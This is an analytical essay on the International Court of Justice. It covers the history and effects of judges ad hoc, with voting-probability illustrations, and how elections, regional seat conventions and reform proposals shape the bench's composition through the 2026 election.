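Lord Phillimore of Britain wanted a judge for each side. Kirchmair recounts from the minutes that Phillimore thought these judges would protect the parties' interests and help the court understand questions that turned on differences between legal systems. Mineichirō Adachi of Japan added that a national judge could help word a judgment so that people in the Far East, with their different traditions, would understand it. Elihu Root of the United States said that states would know there was at least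 one person on the court "who is able to understand them". Donoghue concludes that this kind of confidence became the committee's main reason for having national judges, ahead of equality between the parties.

Bernard Loder of the Netherlands, who became the PCIJ's first President, objected that letting parties choose judges belonged in arbitration, not in a court. He would accept only assessors. Albert de Lapradelle of France asked whether a judge ad hoc could publish a dissent. When Phillimore said yes, de Lapradelle predicted that a national judge would always record his disapproval of a judgment against his country. In the cases Ma and Guo studied, most but not all of the losing states' judges did dissent.

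De Lapradelle hoped that states would one day trust the judges' oath and stop caring who sat. Until then, he wanted any judge whose own state was a party to withdraw and be replaced by an assessor. Phillimore considered assessors impractical, and Root thought their lower rank would satisfy neither great powers nor small ones. The committee held its final discussion in a closed meeting that left no record, so it is uncertain which argument won.

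However, the rule they adopted lets each party add a judge even when neither has a national on the bench. The bench is already balanced in that case, so a wish to cancel votes can't explain this provision, but Phillimore's argument about understanding and Root's about confidence can.

### Why states kept it

Brower and Lando (2020), in *Judges ad hoc of the International Court of Justice*, report that the right to choose a judge survived discussion by a League of Nations committee in 1929, by an Inter-Allied committee that reported in 1944, and at the 1945 meetings that produced the ICJ's Statute. The 1944 committee gave much the same reason as Root, that governments would not fully trust a court on which no judge shared their nationality.

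De Brabandere (2021), in *The Role of the Judge ad hoc in Interstate Litigation*, finds that judges and commentators have for a century repeated the original reasons for having judges ad hoc. Habit has also helped keep the practice in place. Elihu Lauterpacht, a British lawyer who later served as a judge ad hoc, wrote in 1991 that states believed so deeply in "having someone on the tribunal" that abolition was unlikely.

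### Tribunals that exclude nationals

Other bodies exclude nationals of the parties, the option that the 1920 committee rejected. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), Article 8.3 of the dispute settlement understanding bars citizens of the disputing governments from the panel that hears the case, unless the parties agree otherwise. The bar also covers citizens of third parties, which are governments that join the proceedings because they have an interest in the case.

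The World Bank's investment arbitration centre, ICSID, has a looser rule. Under Article 39 of its convention, most of the arbitrators must come from states other than the one in the dispute and the investor's home state, unless the parties have agreed on every arbitrator. A tribunal of three can therefore include only one national of either state, so the ICJ's arrangement of one national for each side would break the rule.

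According to Kirchmair, many judges of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had for decades stepped aside from cases against their own states. In 2009 the court advised that a national judge of the accused state should not hear a complaint brought by an individual, and that the state could not appoint a judge ad hoc for it either. Its new rules confirmed this from January 2010. But the court kept judges ad hoc for disputes between states, and this limits its value as a precedent for reforming the ICJ, which hears no other kind of contentious case.

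### Article 31 step by step

Article 31 of the ICJ's Statute has six paragraphs:

1. A judge who is a national of a party keeps the right to sit.
2. If only one party has a national on the bench, the other may choose a judge.
3. If neither party has one, each may choose a judge.
4. The same rules apply in a chamber, a smaller panel that hears a case in place of the full court.
5. Several parties "in the same interest" count as one party and share one judge.
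6. A judge ad hoc must meet the main conditions that apply to elected judges, make the same declaration of impartiality in open court, and take part on equal terms.

If an elected judge steps aside from a case, that judge's state may choose a replacement. France did this in its case with Djibouti, appointing Gilbert Guillaume after the elected French judge, Ronny Abraham, withdrew.

The parties may also choose judges of the same nationality as a sitting judge, because the ban on two judges from the same state covers only the fifteen elected members. Three French judges, one elected and two ad hoc, sat in the case Qatar brought against the United Arab Emirates in 2018. Two Americans and two Russians sat for a 2016 judgment between Nicaragua and Colombia. None of those judges came from a state in the dispute, so the appointments did not upset the balance between the parties, but they made the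 bench less representative of the world.

Judges ad hoc have a full vote, but in practice they are not fully equal to the elected judges, who take routine decisions, such as setting deadlines, without them. They also have less say over the wording of judgments. Kirchmair cites a commentary by Pieter Kooijmans, a former ICJ judge, and Fernando Bordin, who write that judges ad hoc rarely, if ever, join the drafting committees.

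### Several states on one side

The rule on shared interests should stop a group of allies from filling the bench with judges of their choice. It did so when Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over South West Africa, and when Denmark and the Netherlands faced Germany over the North Sea continental shelf. In 1973 the court also applied it to Britain and Germany, although they had sued Iceland separately over fishing. A British judge already sat on the court, so Germany could not appoint a judge ad hoc.

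Later decisions are hard to reconcile with these. Libya brought separate cases against Britain and the United States over the Lockerbie bombing, and the court found that the two countries did not share an interest. In the case against Britain, Libya therefore faced both a judge ad hoc whom Britain had chosen and the elected American judge.

In 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states over the bombing during the Kosovo war. Five of them already had nationals on the bench, and the court allowed the other five to name judges ad hoc. Milenko Kreća, Yugoslavia's judge ad hoc, said that Yugoslavia would need five judges of its own to restore equality. Brower and Lando report that in 2004 the court kept some of the respondents' judges ad hoc from sitting because the bench already included British, Dutch and French judges. The court did not explain the change from 1999.

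An ally can also avoid the rule by not becoming a party. New Zealand intervened in Australia's whaling case against Japan to give its view of the whaling convention. One of the elected judges was a New Zealander, and Australia had already appointed a judge ad hoc. The judges held that New Zealand was not a party and so could not be a party in the same interest as Australia, although Judge Owada of Japan expressed serious reservations.

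Kooijmans and Bordin conclude that the court's practice has become less consistent and less open about its reasons. The drafters took the idea of party judges from arbitration between two states, and "one judge for each side" has no obvious meaning when a dispute has ten respondents.

### Russia's replacement judge

Ukraine v. Russia, on allegations of genocide, shows how a state's position under Article 31 can change during a case. When Ukraine filed its application in February 2022, Russia had an elected judge, Kirill Gevorgian, so only Ukraine could choose a judge under the second paragraph. It chose Yves Daudet. Russia later lost its seat in the court's elections, and Gevorgian's term ended in February 2024. Neither party then had a national on the bench, so the third paragraph allowed Russia to choose a judge as well, and it chose Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov.

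On 5 December 2025 the judges decided by eleven votes to four that Russia's counter-claims against Ukraine were admissible and formed part of the case. Thirteen elected judges and the two judges ad hoc took part. The result would have been the same even if both judges ad hoc had voted the other way.

In *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia’s Judge Ad Hoc*, an EJIL: Talk! blog post from the same month, Miłosz Gapsa objects that Tuzmukhamedov had not yet made his declaration of impartiality. The Statute requires judges to make it in open court before they take up their duties, but the court had held no hearing on the counter-claims. Gapsa accepts that new judges may attend preparatory meetings before they make the declaration, but he thinks a ruling on counter-claims goes well beyond preparation.

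Readers of the post pointed to several cases in which a judge ad hoc had taken part before making the declaration. The judge whom Australia appointed in the whaling case, for example, took part in the order on New Zealand's intervention months before making hers. Another reader, Quazi Omar Foysal, argued that excluding an undeclared judge ad hoc would put the appointing state at a disadvantage, because the other side's judge might still take part. That is a good reason to let the judge sit, but it does little to justify skipping the declaration because, as Gapsa notes, the court can hold a short public sitting just for that purpose and has done so for other judges ad hoc.

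### What two opposing votes can cancel

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose that fifteen judges vote independently and that each favours the applicant with a probability of 50%. The applicant then wins half the time. Replace one of them with the applicant's own judge, who votes for it 90% of the time. If that judge does so, the applicant needs seven of the other fourteen votes, and if not, it needs eight:

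0.9 × 60.5% + 0.1 × 39.5% = 58.4%

If a judge for the respondent, who votes for the applicant only 10% of the time, replaces another neutral judge, the applicant's chance falls back to 50%. The table also shows the applicant's chance if the two party judges are not equally partisan, or if the other thirteen lean slightly towards the applicant.

| Probability that each judge votes for the applicant | Applicant's chance of winning |
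|---|---|
| Fifteen judges at 50% | 50% |
| One at 90%, fourteen at 50% | 58.4% |
| One at 90%, one at 10%, thirteen at 50% | 50% |
| One at 90%, one at 30%, thirteen at 50% | 54.2% |
| One at 90%, one at 10%, thirteen at 55% | 64.0% |
| Thirteen at 55%, no party judges | 64.4% |

A slight lean toward the applicant among thirteen judges helps it more than one strongly partisan judge does. The two party judges barely offset that lean, because their votes usually cancel and leave the decision to the other thirteen. Removing both party judges therefore gives almost the same result as keeping them. On these figures, the choice that occupied the 1920 committee hardly affects who wins if the two party judges are equally partisan.

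A state that appoints a fair-minded judge is at a disadvantage against an opponent that appoints a loyal one. Kirchmair also worries that the presence of a judge ad hoc might encourage the elected judge from the opposing state to favour that state, in which case balancing would add to the bias it is meant to offset.

The effect of a party's judge also depends on the size of the bench. On a panel of three, a judge with a 90% chance of voting for the applicant would raise the applicant's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Adding a similarly partial judge for the other party would remove this advantage but usually leave the decision to the third member. Excluding the parties' nationals is therefore more attractive for a WTO panel than for the ICJ.

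The ICJ adds judges instead of replacing them, so real benches have sixteen or seventeen members if all the elected judges sit. The votes cancel in the same way, though a bench of sixteen can tie. The assumption that judges vote independently is less realistic, because they hear the same arguments and, as Chang found, usually agree. If the other fourteen judges are unanimous in four cases out of five and vote independently in the fifth, a single party judge raises the applicant's chance of winning by less than two percentage points instead of eight. Donoghue is therefore right that one guaranteed vote out of sixteen or seventeen helps a state little in most cases.

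Agreement among the judges also reduces the effect of a shared lean. If the thirteen always vote together and favour the applicant 55% of the time, the applicant wins 55% of its cases, rather than the 64% it would win if they voted independently. The opposing pair then has no effect, since thirteen votes always defeat two.

Such a lean might have mattered in a dispute over nuclear disarmament. In 2016 the court dismissed the Marshall Islands' claims against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found no legal dispute between the parties. Kirchmair cites a count by Freya Baetens and Tim Kluwen in which six of the eight judges who took this view came from states with nuclear weapons. One case cannot prove that nationality explains those votes, but if nationality does explain them, a single judge ad hoc could have offset only one.

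Persuasion could make a party judge more important than these figures suggest. In the earlier example, the party judge was 90% likely to favour the applicant and the fourteen others were each 50% likely to. If the party judge's arguments make each of the others two percentage points more likely to favour the applicant, the applicant's chance of winning rises from 58.4% to 64.1%. An equally persuasive judge on the other side would offset this. A blindly loyal judge probably would not, since colleagues soon learn to discount what he says. A state may therefore gain more from a judge whom the others respect than from one who is sure to vote for it.

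### An advocate in the deliberation room

The best-known account of what a judge ad hoc should do comes from Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia and Herzegovina appointed in its genocide case against Yugoslavia. In a 1993 separate opinion, he accepted that he had to be impartial. He also believed that a judge ad hoc had a "special obligation" to try to ensure, within reason, that the other judges fully appreciated every relevant argument for the appointing state. He thought that any separate or dissenting opinion by the judge ad hoc should reflect those arguments, but need not accept them.

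Donoghue illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which the judges are starting to think that one exhibit proves State A's point, and the judge ad hoc reminds them of another exhibit that points the other way. She adds that a judge who constantly takes the appointing state's side will lose credibility. Rosalyn Higgins, an earlier President of the court, said that the best judges ad hoc are not "an extra advocate for the team". Several later judges ad hoc have endorsed Lauterpacht's description.

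His father, Hersch Lauterpacht, had argued the opposite. He thought the court could learn all it needed about a state's law and views from the written and oral arguments, or by asking for more information afterwards. Hernández reports that the elder Lauterpacht found a "fatal lack of rationality" in the institution of the judge ad hoc. Thomas Buergenthal, an American who served on the ICJ from 2000 to 2010, made a similar point more recently. He wrote that national law seldom matters in ICJ cases and that explaining a party's arguments is the job of its lawyers.

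The best argument for having a judge ad hoc as well as lawyers is that the lawyers leave before the deliberations begin. If the judges then misread an exhibit, no lawyer can correct them. An elected judge could, but might have less reason to search the record for material that helps one side. How often this happens is unknown because the deliberations are secret. De Brabandere examined who judges ad hoc are, how often states appoint them and what they do on the bench. He finds the claim that they ensure a full understanding of the parties' arguments "not entirely persuasive", and thinks they act as intermediaries less than people assume.

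At a colloquium for the court's fiftieth anniversary, Elihu Lauterpacht described an unspoken assumption that judges ad hoc would inevitably favour the state that appointed them, or come under strong emotional pressure to do so, and he feared that it was correct. His 1993 opinion is therefore best read as a statement of what these judges owe the court, not a claim that they always fulfil that duty. The voting record does not directly show whether they do, since a judge can present a state's argument fairly and still vote for that state, but it gives little sign that the duty leads many of them to vote against the states that appointed them.

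### Whether judges ad hoc make the court look impartial

Donoghue found that over 80% of judges ad hoc in cases from 1946 to 1955 were nationals of the state that appointed them, compared with 18% in cases from 2012 to 2021. She thinks governments now look for people who know the court, have expertise in the subject and will seem fair to the other judges.

Brower and Lando argue that such changes have turned judges ad hoc into a means of making the court as a whole look more impartial. States increasingly appoint former elected judges, who already have a reputation in The Hague to protect. Ten judges ad hoc also won election to the court after their cases had ended, five within three years, and others won it while still serving. Brower was a judge ad hoc and Lando worked for the court when they wrote this, so both knew the institution well but had some reason to view it favorably.

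A judge ad hoc who hopes for a permanent seat may want to show independence, but may also need the support of governments, perhaps including the one that made the appointment. Giorgio Gaja's record illustrates how hard it is to separate these motives. Italy had appointed him in its dispute with Germany, and he had already won election to the court when he agreed in 2012 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity from execution, which protects a state's property from seizure.

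Buergenthal drew a different conclusion from the rise in foreign appointments. He reasoned that a state that picks a foreigner cannot mainly want someone to explain its own law. He also observed that the separate opinions of judges ad hoc rarely show a vote against the state that chose them. Chang found that foreign judges ad hoc side with the appointing state about as often as its own nationals do, which supports Buergenthal's view. Appointing foreigners may make the bench look better without making the votes less predictable.

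Appearance can still matter, because a state that distrusts the court may refuse its jurisdiction. But Brower and Lando's argument is about perceptions, and no one seems to have measured them. De Brabandere says that judges ad hoc may well increase the parties' confidence, but that nobody has shown this with data. He calls the institution a historical anomaly that litigants apparently still value. Their continued use of it shows that they would rather have a judge than not, but not that they would avoid the court if nobody could appoint one.

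### Proposals to do without them

Ian Scobbie, an international lawyer, wrote in 2005 that letting a litigant appoint a judge appeared to breach the principle that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. He doubted that the system had a solid basis. Bruno Simma, the former German judge on the court, and Jan Ortgies accept that such concerns are valid in theory but argue that the practical advantages and the wishes of states outweigh them, at least for now and in disputes between states.

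Kirchmair also draws support from Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge from Guyana who found it hard to reconcile judicial independence with particular judges being named for a case "practically at the behest of the parties". But Shahabuddeen (1990), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, was criticizing the procedure for forming special chambers, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thought about judges ad hoc.

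Buergenthal proposed a rule barring judges from their own states' cases, which he thought would end the need for judges ad hoc. Kirchmair wants judges to step aside whenever their own state is a party, without waiting for a new rule, by using the article of the Statute that permits withdrawal for "some special reason". He relies on Simma's idea that peace, human rights and the environment concern the whole international community and not just the states in a dispute. If judgments now serve that wider community, he argues, a bench that represents only the two parties is out of date. He would have judges step aside in all such cases, including those that don't concern these matters.

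Once the national judge withdraws, the bench may have no national of either party, and the third paragraph of Article 31 appears to let both parties choose a judge. But Kirchmair reads the paragraph as applying only if neither state has a judge among the court's members. He also argues that a judge who withdraws because of nationality is not "unable to sit", the condition in the Rules for naming a replacement.

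Past practice goes against Kirchmair's view. When Simma stepped aside from Liechtenstein's case against Germany, and Gevorgian from an earlier case between Ukraine and Russia, their states appointed replacements. Donoghue withdrew from two cases that Iran had brought against the United States, which then appointed a judge ad hoc. These judges may have had other reasons for leaving, but nothing suggests that the reason would affect a state's right to a replacement. If the reason makes no difference, Kirchmair's proposal would replace an elected national with a judge whom the government had chosen with the dispute in mind.

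Tom Dannenbaum proposes the reverse, a "cosmopolitan" court that treats nationality as irrelevant. It would have no judges ad hoc and no limit on how many elected judges could come from one state. He expects judges to feel less like national representatives if the rules stop treating them that way. Kirchmair replies that nothing guarantees this, because judges would still be attached to their home states and hope for later careers there.

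The Rules of Court already provide a more modest way to do without judges ad hoc, by letting a party offer not to choose one if the other party does the same. Neither Belgium nor the Netherlands chose one in their 1959 border dispute, and neither did Cambodia or Thailand in the Temple of Preah Vihear case. Such an agreement leaves the decision to the elected judges, so a state has little reason to propose it unless it trusts them.

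## Elections and the rule that the bench represent the main legal systems

A judge ad hoc offsets at most one opposing judge, so any balance among the other judges has to come from elections. Under Article 9 of the ICJ Statute, states must bear in mind when electing judges that the court as a whole should represent the main forms of civilization and the principal legal systems of the world. In practice they divide the seats by region, which is a poor guide to legal systems. A mixed bench may offset some bloc bias, but the ICJ hears too few cases for anyone to tell whether it does.

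### A duty to bear something in mind

The drafters of the ICJ's Statute took Article 9 almost unchanged from the PCIJ's, as Mario Oyarzabal notes in *Election of Judges to the International Court of Justice*. The wording did not make the PCIJ very diverse, since 17 of its 31 judges were European.

Nobody can enforce the article in a particular election. It concerns the bench as a whole, but each state votes by secret ballot for individual candidates, and normally only five of the fifteen seats are open. The Statute doesn't list the principal legal systems or set a number of judges for each, and it gives nobody the power to annul an election that leaves one out. Even states that tried to follow the article could split their votes. If some backed an expert in Islamic law and others backed a civil lawyer from West Africa, both candidates might fall short of a majority.

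Bardo Fassbender reads the article as an "appeal" to states, not a legal obligation. Oyarzabal, who cites Fassbender's commentary, calls it a legal requirement. The difference has little effect on elections, because a state could meet even a binding duty by considering the world's legal systems and then voting for an ally.

### Nomination by national groups

Each national group that nominates candidates has up to four members, all named by its state to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a standing list of possible arbitrators. The Statute recommends that each group consult its country's senior legal institutions before nominating anyone (Security Council Report, *November 2014 Monthly Forecast*, 2014), but few groups seem to do so.

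The drafters hoped that leaving nominations to these groups instead of governments would keep politics out. But Oyarzabal points out that the UN sends its request for names to foreign ministries, and that the groups reply through their countries' diplomatic missions in New York. A government can also remove the members of its group and could withhold a name it disliked.

National groups may nominate foreigners, so campaigning starts well before the vote. In the UK government's *UK candidate for the International Court of Justice election 2026* (2026), ministers said they were "delighted to confirm" that the British group, which is supposed to be independent, intended to nominate Dapo Akande. He later received 43 nominations from around the world.

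### Two majorities for one seat

A candidate needs an absolute majority in both the General Assembly (97 of 193 votes) and the Security Council (eight of fifteen), where the permanent members have no veto. If the two bodies prefer different people, they keep voting. After three meetings, either can ask for a joint committee of six to propose a name. If the committee fails, the judges already elected fill the seat from the candidates who have received votes.

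Phoebe Okowa of Kenya won her seat this way on 12 November 2025. Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia had resigned and, as ASIL, the American Society of International Law, notes, his successor would serve only the rest of his term. The United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice* gives the votes in the Assembly:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
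|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe Okowa (Kenya) | 78 | 91 | 104 | 106 |
| Charles Jalloh (Sierra Leone) | 58 | 66 | 61 | 79 |
| Taoheed Elias (Nigeria) | 40 | 31 | 23 | withdrawn |
| Paul Kuruk (Ghana) | 9 | withdrawn | | |

Okowa passed 97 in the third round, but Jalloh had meanwhile won a majority in the Council. In the fourth round she won both.

The jurists of 1920 designed the double vote to protect the great powers, which dominated the Council of the League of Nations. Phillimore argued that without judges from those powers the court would lack "back bone". The double vote no longer protects them well. Oyarzabal lists seven splits between the Council and the Assembly before 1967. The Council's candidate won three, the Assembly's candidate won three, and an outsider won one. In the six splits he lists since then, the Assembly's candidate lost only in 2008. The Assembly's candidates also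 won in 2017 and 2025, which makes seven wins out of eight.

One explanation is that the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen, which diluted the permanent members' votes. The Council's small size may also matter, because a candidate who is behind there may need only two or three states to switch, compared with dozens in the Assembly.

A deadlock between the Security Council and the General Assembly sometimes ends when a government withdraws its candidate. In 2014 the Council preferred Susana Ruiz Cerutti of Argentina, while the Assembly preferred Patrick Robinson of Jamaica. After seven more rounds of voting failed to settle the matter, Argentina withdrew Ruiz Cerutti for the sake of regional unity, according to Security Council Report's *November 2017 Monthly Forecast* (2017).

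### The permanent members' seats

The same forecast explains that the five permanent members of the Security Council usually have a judge on the court, though they have no legal right to one. It predicted that this custom would favour the re-election of Christopher Greenwood, the British judge, in November 2017, but he lost.

Greenwood's opponent for the last open seat was the Indian judge Dalveer Bhandari. According to Firstpost's *ICJ elections*, Bhandari had first run for the Asia-Pacific seat and lost to Nawaf Salam of Lebanon, but another seat was still open because Greenwood had failed to win a majority in the Assembly. Daily Excelsior's *UNGA President holds consultations on ICJ elections* reports that Greenwood led by nine votes to five in the Council, while Bhandari had the support of nearly two-thirds of the Assembly. Britain then withdrew Greenwood's candidacy.

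Oyarzabal suggests that Britain lost European support because of its decision to leave the European Union, and African votes because of its dispute with Mauritius over the Chagos Archipelago. The ballots are secret, so these explanations are guesses. But both concern Britain rather than Greenwood's work as a judge, and voting on that basis would be hard to reconcile with a rule that states elect judges regardless of nationality.

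In 2023 Russia's judge, Kirill Gevorgian, also failed to win another term, and a Romanian, Bogdan Aurescu, took the Eastern European seat that Russians had always held. The Council needed five rounds to complete the election, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Five Judges to International Court of Justice*. Oyarzabal has no doubt that the invasion of Ukraine played a part. The loss gave Russia the right to choose a judge ad hoc in Ukraine's case against it.

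A candidate needs eight votes for a majority in the Council, and the ten non-permanent members can supply them without any permanent member. Oyarzabal's view that a candidate needs the support of at least some permanent members therefore overstates their power. Their advantage comes from voting in the Council in every election, while other states sit there for only two years at a time, so they can offer support in return for votes more reliably than any other state.

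Britain recovered its seat on 3 November 2026. According to *CIJ elige nuevos jueces y ninguno es latino*, an opinion piece in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, the government had placed Akande on the International Law Commission, the UN body of 34 jurists that helps develop international law, and announced his candidacy 26 months before the vote. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK judge takes on key role in upholding international law*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham praised Akande's "independent expertise" and, in the same sentence, said he was proud that Akande was "representing the UK". Akande pledged to apply the law impartially.

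France has had a judge on the court continuously since 1946. Its last three, including François Alabrune, elected in 2026, had all run the foreign ministry's legal department and represented France before the court. Choosing a judge for a general outlook does not determine how that judge will vote. Gilbert Guillaume, one of the three, later voted against France while sitting as its judge ad hoc.

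### The bench from February 2027

Besides Akande and Alabrune, the winners in 2026 were Okowa, Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan and Rena Lee of Singapore. WAM's *UN elects five judges to International Court of Justice* (2026) reports that nine candidates stood and four won in the first round. The fifth seat took three rounds. Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez of Ecuador won nine votes in the Council but 73 in the Assembly, and withdrew. Okowa then won with 183 votes in the Assembly and 13 in the Council, according to Africanews' *Kenya’s Phoebe Okowa elected to International Court of Justice* (2026).

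UN members belong to five regional groups, which informally divide many posts among themselves. The regional distribution of ICJ seats has roughly matched that of the Security Council, which also has fifteen members. The table compares that pattern with the bench that takes office on 6 February 2027.

| Regional group | Usual seats | Judges' countries from February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | Kenya, South Africa, Uganda |
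| Asia and the Pacific | 3 | China, Japan, Jordan, Singapore |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | Romania, Slovakia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | Mexico |
| Western Europe and others | 5 | Australia, France, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

Latin America's loss of a seat broke no rule, because no rule entitles it to two. El Espectador attributes the loss to poor organization. Brazil put up no successor to its judge, and Peru told the Assembly that it had not nominated the Peruvian candidate, who received five votes. The African states, by contrast, united when Sierra Leone withdrew its candidate in Kenya's favour. El Espectador reports that Latin America will have a single judge for the first time since 1946, but Oyarzabal's figures show that it also had only one in 1993.

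The election also reversed a trend that Oyarzabal described in 2024. Permanent members of the Security Council were then losing seats on the court, while Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which all want to become permanent members, each had a judge. From 2027, four of the five permanent members will have judges, and Brazil and India will not.

### Region and legal system

On a rough classification by country, six of the new bench's judges will come from common-law systems, where past judgments are a main source of law: Australia, Kenya, Singapore, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another six will come from civil-law systems, which rely mainly on codes: France, Germany, Japan, Mexico, Romania and Slovakia. China, Jordan and South Africa fit neither label well. Despite the even split, Jordan will be the only Muslim-majority country with a judge, and no judge will come from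 French-speaking Africa.

Africa is the clearest case of a region keeping its seats while losing legal variety. Oyarzabal describes an older pattern of one judge from the Arab north, one from a French-speaking civil-law country and one from an English-speaking common-law country. In the 2023 election a South African replaced a Moroccan. When Yusuf resigned, the regional convention ensured that another African would succeed him, but all four candidates came from countries that had inherited English common law.

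Judges' careers can also span more than one category. Akande, who will hold a Western seat, has both British and Nigerian nationality and first qualified as a lawyer in Nigeria. Okowa took her first degree in Nairobi, but earned her doctorate at Oxford and became a professor in London. The Statute treats a person with two nationalities as a national of the state where he or she ordinarily exercises civil and political rights. This rule determines which seat a judge fills, regardless of the legal tradition that shaped the judge.

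Three of the five winners had also served on the International Law Commission. Shared training and careers probably help judges understand one another, and may weaken loyalty to a region. They also give the bench a common outlook that a wider range of nationalities would not change.

Most states have never had a judge. Oyarzabal counted 144 such states among the 193 UN members in 2024, and the election of the first judges from Kenya and Singapore has since reduced the number to 142. His count includes Iran and Israel, which Antonio Remiro Brotóns places on an unofficial "blacklist" of states whose nationals cannot win for political reasons.

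Oyarzabal doubts that a lack of representation keeps states away from the court. Countries that had never had a judge on it brought 93 of the 162 cases filed since 1949 and made 43 of the 74 declarations accepting its jurisdiction in advance. But they used the court less per country. They brought about 0.65 cases each, against 1.4 for the 49 countries that had had a judge, and 30% of them had accepted jurisdiction in advance, against 63%. The 49 tend to be larger countries and older members of the UN, which could also explain the gap, so neither the totals nor the per-country figures show whether having a judge makes a state more willing to use the court.

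Changes over time support Oyarzabal's view better. Latin American states became some of the court's most frequent users while their seats fell from four to two. Western European states brought 25 of 46 cases up to 1978 but six of 52 between 1979 and 2005, although they had four judges throughout the later period. The right to choose a judge ad hoc may also make an elected seat less important to states.

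### Whether a mixed bench offsets bloc bias

Evidence of bloc bias in the ICJ's recent votes is mixed. If such bias exists, the leanings of opposing blocs on a representative bench would cancel out, like those of a pair of party judges, provided the blocs are about equally large and equally biased.

Oyarzabal counted six "Western" judges in 2024. The count includes the judges from Slovakia and Romania because EU membership has brought those countries' legal systems closer to Western Europe's. Akande's election raises the number to seven, one short of a majority.

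As a hypothetical example, suppose that a Western state faces a non-Western one, the law is evenly balanced, and each of the seven judges has a 60% chance of voting for the Western state. If the other eight are neutral and all the judges vote independently, the Western state wins 64% of such cases. If four of the eight lean equally far toward the non-Western state, the Western state wins 56%. The advantage disappears only if seven of the eight do. Judges usually agree with one another, so the real effect of such a lean would be smaller.

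A bench that is balanced for one dispute can also be unbalanced for another. In Chang's data, judges from former colonial powers voted differently from judges from former colonies in disputes over trusteeship. A bench with equal numbers of Western and non-Western judges might still favour one side in a case between two African neighbours, or between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

A representative bench can also include judges who have already argued one side of a dispute. Ynetnews' *‘Troubling résumés’* reports that Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the UN, questioned whether some of the judges elected in 2026 could be impartial toward Israel. Hmoud had argued against Israel on Jordan's behalf in two advisory proceedings, and Okowa had acted for Namibia in one of them. The Statute bars judges from any case in which they have already acted as counsel, but does not expressly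 bar them from a related one. Other governments could raise similar objections to any candidate who has spent years representing a state, as many of the strongest candidates have.

The voting studies by Posner and de Figueiredo, Ma and Guo, Chang and Dyevre measure judges' bias, but they don't test whether mixing judges of different nationalities makes the results fairer. The elections offer a way to test this, because they change the bench every three years for reasons usually unrelated to pending cases. Researchers could compare how Western states fare when there are more or fewer Western judges.

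The court has had too few cases for this comparison. Reliably detecting a fall from 56% to 50% would take about a thousand cases with each kind of bench, and even a fall from 64% to 50% would take about two hundred with each. By early 2024, states had filed 162 cases in the court's history. They may also choose when to sue based on who the judges are, which would bias the comparison.

### Other ways to compose a court

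The ECtHR has one judge for each member state, while the ICJ has judges from only some states. Each state nominates three candidates for its seat on the ECtHR, and they compete only with one another, so nationality cannot decide the winner. If the ICJ used the same system, it would have 193 judges. They would have to sit in smaller panels, and the dispute over who represents whom would shift to how those panels were chosen.

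The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, has eighteen judges and written regional minimums. States must vote for a minimum number of candidates from any region that is short of judges, at least in the early rounds, and a similar rule applies to men and women. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea goes further by reserving at least three of its 21 seats for each regional group. Either rule gives a region more protection than Latin America had at the ICJ in 2026. But the African judges on either court could still all come from common-law countries.

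A three-member WTO panel is too small to represent the world's legal systems, so the WTO excludes the parties' citizens and relies on neutrality instead. The ICJ's fifteen judges can represent several legal traditions but not most states, and the unwritten convention leaves governments to argue over which to include.

### Proposals for reform and the case for leaving elections alone

Lawyers have proposed changes to the Statute since at least the 1950s, including more judges, a longer term without re-election and an end to the Security Council's role. An amendment must be approved by two-thirds of UN members and ratified by all five permanent members, so any of the five can block a change that would weaken its position.

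Oyarzabal therefore looks for measures that the General Assembly, the UN Secretary-General and individual states could adopt by themselves. He would have the Assembly reallocate the seats among the regions by resolution, as it did for the International Law Commission in 1981. Africa, Asia and the West would each have three seats, and Latin America and Eastern Europe would each have two. The other two would rotate every nine years among all the groups except Eastern Europe.

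Under this plan the West would fall from five seats to three or four. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could fill its three fixed seats, leaving Germany, Italy, Australia and other Western states to compete for a rotating one. The plan would still allocate seats by region, so it would give Latin America a firmer claim to two seats but would not stop Africa's three judges from coming from similar legal systems. A resolution that also listed, before each election, the legal traditions missing from the bench would be closer to the wording of Article 9, though states would argue over the list.

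He also wants states to stop favouring compatriots of a judge who dies or resigns when they fill the vacant seat. In ten such elections, a compatriot of the departing judge ran against candidates from other countries and won eight times. This practice gives judges a reason to resign early so that a compatriot can succeed them. The convention may already be weakening, since in 2025 a Jordanian replaced Salam, who is Lebanese, and a Kenyan replaced Yusuf, who is Somali.

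Oyarzabal's third proposal is to vet candidates and question them in public. The ICC has had an advisory committee since 2011, which checks references and interviews every nominee, and in 2023 it added a procedure for reporting misconduct. The ECtHR has a panel that reviews each government's three names in private. Oyarzabal thinks both bodies have reduced politicization and improved appointments, but he gives no data.

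Vetting also has little effect if governments can ignore it. El Espectador reports that Colombia withdrew its candidate for the ICC in September 2026 without a public explanation, although the committee had given her one of the best assessments. In 2019, the ICC's members began encouraging states to describe their national selection procedures. By February 2026, information was available on 36 of these procedures, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC judicial elections 2026*.

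Finally, Oyarzabal proposes that Security Council members abstain in the Assembly, so that no state votes twice for the same seat. Fifteen votes out of 193 rarely decide the Assembly's choice, so the main benefit would be to limit bargaining. A Council member can now promise its two votes to different candidates. But each member would have to give up a valuable vote without knowing whether the others would do the same.

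None of these measures removes the prospect of re-election, even though judges at the ECtHR favoured their own governments less once they could no longer be re-elected. In 2026 Hmoud and Okowa sat on the ICJ while seeking votes from governments that might appear before them. Without any amendment, national groups could refuse to renominate sitting judges, but a group that did so alone would mostly harm its own country's candidate.

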